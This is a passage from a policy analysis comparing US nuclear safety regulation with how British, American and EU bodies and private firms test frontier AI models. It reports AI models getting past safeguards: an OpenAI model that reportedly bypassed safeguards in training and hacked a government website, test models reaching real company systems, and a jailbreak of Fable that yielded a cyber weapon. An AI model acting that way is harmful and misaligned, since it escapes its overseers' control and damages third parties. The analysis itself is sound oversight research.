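GAO reported that most stakeholders and NRC officials were "not concerned about NRC's ability to ensure safety", according to the passage Freedom Bunker quotes. These people know the agency well, but their expectations do not measure the quality of its reviews. Half the stakeholders GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff, so many of them were probably companies or advisers with an interest in faster reviews. GAO also wrote that staff departures had increased concerns about the stability of the workforce, and that it was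 too soon to assess whether greater efficiency had made up for the losses.

### A research office that Congress protects

In 2026 the NRC carried out its largest reorganization since 1987, under President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The reorganization created an Office of Advanced Reactors, which brings together the engineers, scientists and others who review new designs. Like Japan's merger, this puts technical staff close to the officials who manage the reviews.

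The NRC could not abolish its research office, because the 1974 act requires one. The agency says it will instead "right-size" the research programme and draw on related work, including DOE's at the national laboratories, according to *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The office also takes over technical training.

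The act gives the commissioners wide freedom to choose what research they need, so they can keep the office and still reduce its programme to very little. The NRC has not said how large the programme should be, so it is too early to say that this reduces the agency's ability to check claims. The NRC has also long relied on DOE's research, for example by using DOE's reactor codes.

DOE studies what its own programmes need. If it wants to know whether a new fuel can run hotter, it may have no reason to study how that fuel fails after five years. A smaller research office at the regulator would have less money to study such questions itself and fewer people able to recognise that they needed study.

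### Reusing DOE and military test data

The executive order also directed the NRC to create a faster route for reactor designs that DOE or the Department of Defense had already tested. The NRC proposed a rule to do this in the Federal Register on 2 April (NRC, 2026). In a press release four days later, Jeremy Bowen, director of the new reactor office, said the NRC would build on the other departments' work, "not repeat it" (NRC, 2026).

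The NRC approved its final rule on reactor demonstration data in October 2026. A company that has run a demonstration reactor under the Department of Energy or the Department of War can use the resulting analyses and measurements in its application for a commercial licence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the company must still show that the commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

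The rule was due to take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, which the NRC expected within about a week. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that when the agency published guidance on the new route on 23 November, it said it was publishing the rule separately, so it is unclear whether the rule was in force by early December. The guidance took effect immediately, but companies do not have to follow it.

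The NRC received 136 separate comments on the proposal. Supporters, including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, complained that ordinary licensing was slow and expensive. Opponents, including the anti-nuclear groups Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), objected that the rule would change the safety standard. Other critics warned that the military might keep some of the evidence secret, and that the departments accept different levels of risk than the NRC allows at commercial plants.

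FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC responded by adding a subsection confirming that safety standards stay the same. It also stated that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". This answers the legal objection well, but the executive order told the NRC to consider only risks that arise from the new application, not those the other departments had already addressed, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026). Reviewers may find it hard to reopen a question that DOE considers settled.

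Nieh told senators in May that there would be no "rubber-stamping" and no skipped steps. If DOE had tested a fuel, he said, the NRC would look at how the data met its requirements rather than recreate the tests. FedScoop reports that he did not directly answer questions about how the NRC would judge whether the data were valid.

Repeating a sound fuel test would usually waste money, but reviewers need to know what the test can show. Suppose a demonstration reactor runs for 18 months and DOE measures its fuel temperatures perfectly, but the commercial version will keep its fuel in the core for five years. DOE's data don't show how well the pellets will conduct heat after the first 18 months. The company must point out differences that could affect safety, but it may not see this one as important. The applicant in the pipe-break example thought the ageing of its pellets hardly mattered. A reviewer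 who doesn't know how fuel changes with age may accept the measurements because they are accurate, instead of asking for more evidence.

DOE's own conflict of interest gives the NRC another reason to examine the data closely. The fraud at Halden showed that reviewers may need the raw signals as well as the finished results.

### The advisory committee's research reviews

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, has reviewed the NRC's safety research every three years. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule in the Federal Register that would end these reviews. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). If it receives them, the NRC can still pursue the change through a proposed rule it issued at the same time.

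The executive order had told the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* explains that, by law, the committee must advise on the hazards of reactors and on proposed safety standards. Under the rule, it would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and no longer receive licence renewal applications. It would also lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. The rule sets a minimum of seven members. The committee recently had nine, and the law allows up to 15.

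Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise where it mattered most. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the rule, saying it reflected the committee's task of advising on the safety of new technology. Nine part-time experts can reasonably spend less time on routine renewals and more on unfamiliar reactors.

The case for ending the research reviews is weaker. The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save about $390,000 a year, or roughly 0.04 per cent of its 2025 budget. The research reviews account for only part of that saving, and they would end just as the agency cuts its research programme and starts to rely more on DOE's. The commissioners could still ask the committee to review the research, but that would invite criticism of their own cuts. The committee has sometimes been critical, as when its members questioned the choice of accidents for SOARCA.

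### Is the NRC more efficient or less capable?

According to Freedom Bunker, the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor, in September 2026 after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. An earlier estimate for such a permit was 36 months. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, said the agency had also completed its fastest ever second renewal of a reactor licence, in little more than half the time that was usual two years earlier (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*).

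More staff would not necessarily have helped. The NRC grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 to prepare for a wave of applications, most of which came to nothing. The agency still took nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Douglas Weaver, another commissioner, says the NRC is changing how it reviews reactors instead of trying to do the same work faster with fewer people. NRC officials told GAO that with such changes the agency could need about 300 fewer full-time posts.

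Critics reply that a review may be shorter because the reviewers asked fewer questions. They also object to cuts outside licensing. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN report, says NRC officials proposed cutting yearly inspection hours at nuclear plants by 40 per cent, though inspectors stationed at the plants would stay. One staff member told Nilsen that NRC inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane compared the greater reliance on the industry's own checks with Japan before Fukushima.

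The critics' main point is sound, but their comparison with Japan goes too far, because the NRC still has many more experts than Japan's old regulator had and can still refuse a licence. The BWRX-300 is a fairly easy test for the NRC, which has reviewed boiling-water reactors for decades. Crowell told senators that the agency could meet its deadlines because it was reviewing more or less one application at a time. He was less sure that it could review several different technologies at once or had the right skills for them (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*).

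### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Fast reviews could mean that the NRC has become more efficient or that it has become less careful. Accidents are too rare to show soon enough which is true. A better test would be to have a second team repeat a completed review without seeing the first team's questions.

Suppose the NRC's reviewers found 20 significant problems in an application, and the second team found 15, including 12 that the NRC had also found. The NRC's share of the second team's problems would be 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all the problems, there were about 25 in total (20 ÷ 0.8), and it missed about five. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to miss the hardest problems. But auditors could repeat the exercise on a similar application that the NRC reviewed before 2025. The critics would be right if the NRC's share had fallen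 from 80 to 60 per cent, but the NRC would have a strong case if its share had stayed the same while reviews took half as long.

ONR or another foreign regulator could supply the second team, since a DOE laboratory would often have a conflict of interest. The companies would have to agree to share confidential designs. One or two applications would not be enough for firm conclusions.

Other evidence would be easier to collect. The NRC could publish how many specialists it has in each important subject, and how many of them could do a confirmatory analysis themselves. Its planning tool, once finished, should provide some of this. The NRC could also record how often its reviewers asked for more evidence on a design that DOE had tested, and whether the answer changed the design or the licence conditions. If reviewers never asked for more evidence in ten such applications, DOE's tests might have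 been excellent, but the NRC would need to show that someone on its staff could have recognized a bad test.

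## How governments obtain the expertise to test AI models

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests advanced AI models. These bodies are much younger than the nuclear organizations. Britain and the United States have no AI licensing authority for their bodies to advise, and those bodies depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. The EU's body has had legal power to demand access since August 2026.

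Testers mainly want to know what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a dangerous virus. They also test its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse such requests. If a model refuses every hacking task, testers can't measure its hacking skill, so they need a version without safeguards. For most leading American models, only the developer can supply one. Open-weight models are an exception, because the developer publishes the model's files and anyone can download and alter them.

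### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its experts, including more than 100 technical staff, work inside government, as Japan's nuclear experts do, but no regulator uses AISI's findings to grant or refuse licences.

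AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*, which calls it the best-funded agency of its kind. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over four years, this would add £30 million a year, nearly half of what AISI now spends. Taxpayers fund the tests, so AISI does not need fees from the companies it examines.

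The government is also building related expertise elsewhere. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own). The government also set aside £165 million for work on biological threats, including a new laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

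AISI's weakness is that it relies on developers to give it models voluntarily, often before release, and the most important of these developers are American. AISI chooses what to publish, but a company that disliked its reports could stop supplying models. The US government may also influence which models AISI gets. In October, Britain's AI minister said AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The next day, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the American testing programme could tell whether its unpublished rules prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

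### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April 2026, AISI reported how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had performed in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking control of it. A model has to use what it obtains in one step, such as a stolen password, to carry out later ones.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

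In a chain of 32 steps, a small gain in reliability makes a large difference. If every step is equally hard and the model has one try at each, a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps would finish about 3 per cent of its attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 96.3 per cent, it would finish about 30 per cent (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Real steps vary in difficulty, but a model can still go from almost always failing to regularly succeeding between one release and the next.

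Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview is capable of the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Ten failures would not have shown that the model was incapable of the attack, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of success fails ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once, for the same reason that the applicant in the pipe-break example ran its code 59 times.

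The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore did not conclude that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. But real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, they would have an 83 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵).

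### The American centre and its agreements

The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

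No act of Congress protects the centre, so an administration can rename, redirect or shrink it without a change in the law. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The NRC's 2019 agreement with Sandia alone had a ceiling of about $13 million a year.

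The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities.

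A separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, covers evaluations of AI tools that the government is considering using (NIST). A developer whose model does poorly could lose the sale but could still release the model to everyone else.

The centre has published much less about American models than about foreign ones. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and an assessment of Kimi K3 conducted jointly with AISI. All three are Chinese open-weight models, so the centre did not need the developers' permission to test them or publish the results. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre has continued to issue general guidance, such as a document on preparing for incidents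 during training and testing.

It also has trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. He had given up Anthropic shares to take the post, but White House officials worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Many people who know how to test leading models have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that rules them out has few candidates left.

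Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since a president who values the centre's work may also want to control it.

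NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists official duties for the centre beyond testing, including protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping the United States dominate international standards. The centre is therefore partly a promoter of the industry whose products it tests. The IAEA's guidance on nuclear experts treats even close links to a promoter as a conflict of interest.

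### Nuclear-weapons knowledge and the national laboratories

The centre leads only unclassified evaluations and works with other agencies on classified ones. Much of what testers need to know about nuclear weapons is secret by law, so an ordinary company cannot judge whether a model's answer about a bomb design is correct. DOE has the expertise to do so because its laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

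In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees Sandia, to find out whether Anthropic's models might help someone build a nuclear weapon. Government specialists questioned the models. The two organizations then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It should flag a question about how to shape a bomb's core but not a student's question about how fission works. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had been right about 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests.

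For this kind of test, a laboratory's specialists already have the necessary security clearances and knowledge, which extra funding could not quickly provide, and the government pays them mainly for other work. Federal experts also exchange findings through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. When the government formed it in 2024, its members included ten DOE laboratories.

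DOE also wants AI to succeed. Through its Genesis Mission, begun in November 2025, the department is working with AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to speed up scientific research. A laboratory could therefore use a company's models in its research while helping to judge whether they are dangerous. Outsiders learn little about these judgements because detailed results could reveal secrets.

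### The NSA's secret threshold

In June 2026, Trump gave another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), a central part in testing AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required several departments to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's ability is high enough to make it a "covered frontier model".

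Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or government approval before release.

There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Outsiders would not know how the NSA set the threshold or whether it treated companies equally.

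Another objection is to the NSA both setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that one agency should not do both, because nobody outside it could catch its mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, the same type of organization as the NRC's waste centre in Texas. Some, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and experience with AI. Agencies would still make the final decision.

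The government finished the detailed rules by 1 August but did not publish them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies had not seen the rules before a briefing on 4 August, and predicted that they would resemble the evaluations already under way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the rules were still unpublished, and they remained so in mid-October. In nuclear regulation, experts sometimes delay or withhold individual findings, but applicants can read the rules before submitting a design.

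### The EU AI Office

The European Union has the firmest legal basis. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these companies. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

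The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it can require access through the developer's ordinary programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

The AI Office has said it has more than 125 staff, but these include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers, so it buys some of its technical expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The work included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control over AI, hacking and harmful manipulation. The EU budget pays for this, not the developer under investigation. Like the NRC, the office has to be an "intelligent customer", with enough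 expertise of its own to specify the work and judge the results.

The office can also call on a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. They can advise on test methods or help with an evaluation. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert". This gives outside experts a formal way to raise problems that officials have missed or are reluctant to investigate.

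The Commission must protect trade secrets and has no general duty to publish its evaluations. An AI Office evaluation might therefore remain as private as one by CAISSI, even though the Commission could base a fine on it.

### Private evaluators

Developers also arrange tests by private organizations. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research in London looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills and safeguards.

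METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide access to their models. A nonprofit in this position may lose access to the next model if it publishes an unwelcome result. Irregular sells its services to developers, and a contractor that alarms its customers too often may lose their business.

In 2026, AI models reached the systems of real companies during tests that Irregular was running. Hacking tests carry this danger because testers tell the model to attack something, and if they leave a route open to the internet, the model may attack a real system by mistake. The review of a nuclear safety calculation has no close parallel, since the computer code can predict a pipe break but cannot cause one.

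Evaluators need to know how to contain a model as well as measure it. They have to check every connection before the test, watch what the model does and be able to stop it at once. Nobody in the United States or Britain needs a licence to run such tests. CAISSI's guidance on incidents is a start, but a developer can ignore it when choosing a contractor.

AISI also simulates networks, and a government laboratory can make the same mistakes in setting one up. Running dangerous tests in fewer, better protected places would reduce the chances of something going wrong, but it would also leave fewer independent teams to notice one another's errors.

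### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company could watch a model during training, when some of the year's incidents happened. In September, for example, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent such incidents. Embedded evaluators could also notice if staff ignored a warning or changed a test after a bad result.

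But these evaluators would depend on the company for access. Neither pledge is legally binding, and a company could withdraw its pledge or choose evaluators it expected to be sympathetic. Their independence would depend largely on whether they can publish their findings, or take them to a government, without asking the company first.

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, include the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's companies, and OpenAI's president, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Under the accord, each company should have an internal team that monitors its models, commission independent external assessments, and set up an independent board committee to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes the faults they identify.

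Auditors of this kind could be useful, because a board that has received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance after an accident, but the company still hires the auditor. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", and by early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do next. Its work includes reviewing how companies report breaches, so it may propose stronger duties for those companies. It has no testing laboratory of its own.

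### Who can stop a release

Developers can release a model without approval from any of these bodies, whereas a nuclear plant needs its regulator's approval. AISI and CAISI can only advise, but the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the company if it refuses. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

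| Body | How it gets access to models | Who learns the results | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers agree | The developer, the government and, if AISI publishes, the public | Advice only |
| US CAISSI | Developers agree | The developer and the government; few public reports | Advice only |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Developers agree | The government, and developers where it sees fit | Decides which models count as "covered"; cannot refuse a release |
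| DOE laboratories | Through agreements between developers and the government | Mainly the government and the developer | Advice only |
| EU AI Office | By law, if necessary | The Commission, which may publish | Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
| Private and embedded evaluators | Developers agree | The developer; publication varies | Advice only |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company hires it | A committee of the company's board | Advice only; the company decides |

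The US government has nevertheless stopped models by other means. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order ruled out compulsory licensing on the basis of its testing programme, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

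The department did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely used export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement by letter without first consulting the public. He finds this plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

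The technical evidence behind the order was also disputed. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow loophole and a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

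CAISI had the expertise to examine such a dispute, but the public never saw a CAISI assessment that could show who was right. The government had used its power to stop a model without giving outsiders the kind of evidence that a nuclear regulator's experts normally have to provide.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that testing is now voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but its reasoning here is sound. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

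Days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block models. But he wanted such decisions to be based on a third-party assessment and protected against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if the government discloses its action and the courts can review it.

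## Which of the nuclear arrangements would suit AI testing?

Governments that want to base decisions about AI models on technical evidence have to decide where the people who produce it should work. As in nuclear regulation, they can employ testers within government, set up a separate expert agency, or contract with laboratories and firms. Each option has advocates, though few of them discuss nuclear support organizations directly.

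### The case for each arrangement

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most systematic case for in-house testers. It compares nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and divides each audit into writing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Government bodies did more of this work themselves where failures could harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to verify. Aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants fit that description, and advanced AI may too. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that examine a model's internals or bear on national security. It suggests that private firms could run standard question sets and check a developer's management, under public supervision.

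One study estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of government auditors for AI. This is a rough guess. Scaling up the 40 or so people who audit nuclear cybersecurity to match the AI industry's revenue gives 1,250 to 2,000 auditors, but the same method gives 100 to 200 when it starts from medical devices. The study acknowledges that revenue may not predict how much auditing an industry needs. It also shows who audits each industry but not whether the audits work, and its nuclear case does not cover reactor safety.

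Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already works this way. A columnist in Mint argues that it has no commercial conflicts of interest, and that its distance from Silicon Valley helps. Many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join, including some who came from the companies whose models they now test.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) cites the NRC as a precedent for a separate body. Sunstein wants a commission of about five members that could investigate companies, demand reports and issue emergency orders. He would like it to be independent of the president, but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it so. He leaves open whether it should license models or take money from AI companies, and does not discuss where it would find its technical experts. The NRC had the same problem in 1974, when it received the power to license reactors but none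 of the laboratories.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes an expert standards body that would review leading models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a requirement. He bases it on FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms and is funded by them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares such funding to the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It would let AI companies pay for shared test equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. France's solution was to have nuclear operators pay a levy towards IRSN but let Parliament and ministers set the amount.

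Hassabis would also use the national laboratories for tests relevant to national security, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Mingyan Liu recommends federally funded research centres in her Federation of American Scientists article. Their sponsors restrict their outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

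In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a policy professor in San Diego, recommends a different nuclear institution, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies set it up after Three Mile Island, and experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, says this worked because the industry supplied the best experts. But INPO never replaced the NRC, which could shut a plant whose operator ignored its peers, and Victor thinks the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. AI companies also compete more directly than most electricity companies did in 1979, and he concedes that few would lend key employees or risk their trade secrets.

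### Speed, equipment and measurement

The NRC took 14 months to approve construction of the first BWRX-300, which was fast by its standards. In June 2026 the US government was dealing with Anthropic's Fable 5 and, two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An AI tester that took 14 months would report on a model its developer had already replaced, probably more than once. OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases to involve "careful, time-consuming planning", as at nuclear plants, according to Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). Developers have pushed for less time. The draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30.

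Nuclear experts do most of their preparation before an application arrives, by maintaining computer codes and running experiments. AI testers can do the same by keeping tests, simulated networks and signed contracts ready. But the formal exchanges between nuclear regulators and their experts are too slow for AI testing. IRSN needed almost five months to answer ASN's first questions about stress corrosion in EDF's reactors. An AI developer can change a model or its safeguards the day after a test, so a test result goes out of date much faster than the review of a reactor design.

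The argument for national laboratories was strongest where they owned something the regulator and the industry lacked, such as Sandia's fire-test canyon. In AI, the companies hold the models, much of the computing power and most of the specialists. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the companies grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Even a laboratory with an excellent supercomputer cannot test a model unless the developer shares it.

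Some tests do need the laboratories, which hold the secrets needed to judge answers about nuclear weapons and can simulate systems that nobody would let a model attack in reality. Sandia and the Department of Energy (DOE) are developing STAISYS, a project to evaluate AI in simulated energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. This is a good reason to use Sandia for questions about power grids, but not for every test.

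Measurement is a harder problem because AI testers have no theory comparable to the laws of heat transfer. In the pipe-break example, the two sides disagreed about old fuel pellets, but both accepted those laws, and an experiment could settle the dispute. Suppose one team gives a model basic tools, and it completes a simulated attack in 1 of 20 attempts. A second team gives the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeds in 9 of 20. Both results are valid, but the second is better evidence of what an attacker might achieve. A third team might do better still. A government could not set a limit for AI comparable to the 2,200 °F limit without also specifying the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts.

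The contrast is less sharp for the hardest nuclear questions. NUREG-1150 relied on expert judgement for these and reported how widely the experts disagreed. AI testers can do the same, but they also need time for research, because a contractor that only runs the tests it receives will keep using them after they no longer distinguish between models. IRSN and GRS spent roughly 40 to 50 per cent of their budgets on research. A standing public body could match that share more easily than a firm that works from order to order.

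### Advice without a licence

EDF had to answer IRSN's questions to get ASN's approval, whereas an AI developer in the United States or Britain can stop answering a tester's questions at any time. The June executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now accept that a new body should be able to limit access to models it considers too dangerous, but they have not created one.

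A separate agency most needs a legal right of access. France's IRSN could publish an opinion that embarrassed EDF and still receive EDF's next file. If AISI became a separate agency and published a damning report, the developer could refuse to supply its next model. An agency like IRSN would therefore suit the European Union better for now, because the Commission can demand access by law.

In-house testers have the same weakness, but their government may be able to pressure the developer in other ways, for example as a customer. That may give them more access than a separate agency would have, while also exposing them to more political influence over how they use it.

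### Laboratories with AI partners

DOE's laboratories already work with companies whose models they might have to judge. Oak Ridge has connected Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites and improves computer code, to its Frontier supercomputer through an early-access programme. An Oak Ridge scientist said in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that AlphaEvolve had cut some tasks from months, or potentially years, to days. According to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*, Brookhaven is leading a $14.2 million project to build an AI model of the electricity grid, with partners including Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Amazon's cloud business.

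Neither research project gives a laboratory the job of evaluating its partner's models. But if the government asked Oak Ridge to test Google's next model for hacking ability, scientists there who rely on early access to AlphaEvolve would have a reason to stay on good terms with Google.

Section 170A would require a laboratory to disclose such a relationship if the NRC were the customer and both jobs were in the same technical area. They arguably are, since improving code and finding weaknesses in it require similar skills. The section does not cover tests for other agencies. A simple equivalent would require laboratories to list their AI partnerships before accepting a test, and the government to publish the list.

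Choosing another laboratory may not be enough, because the laboratories' owner, the Department of Energy, is also promoting AI. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its Genesis Mission as an effort to "secure technological leadership", and Oak Ridge leads or contributes to 41 of the mission's 300 projects. The federally funded research centres that Liu recommends look safer, but she relies on their sponsors to restrict outside work, and Oak Ridge is also such a centre. The government would have to check which outside work each sponsor allows.

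### Ten days with a new model

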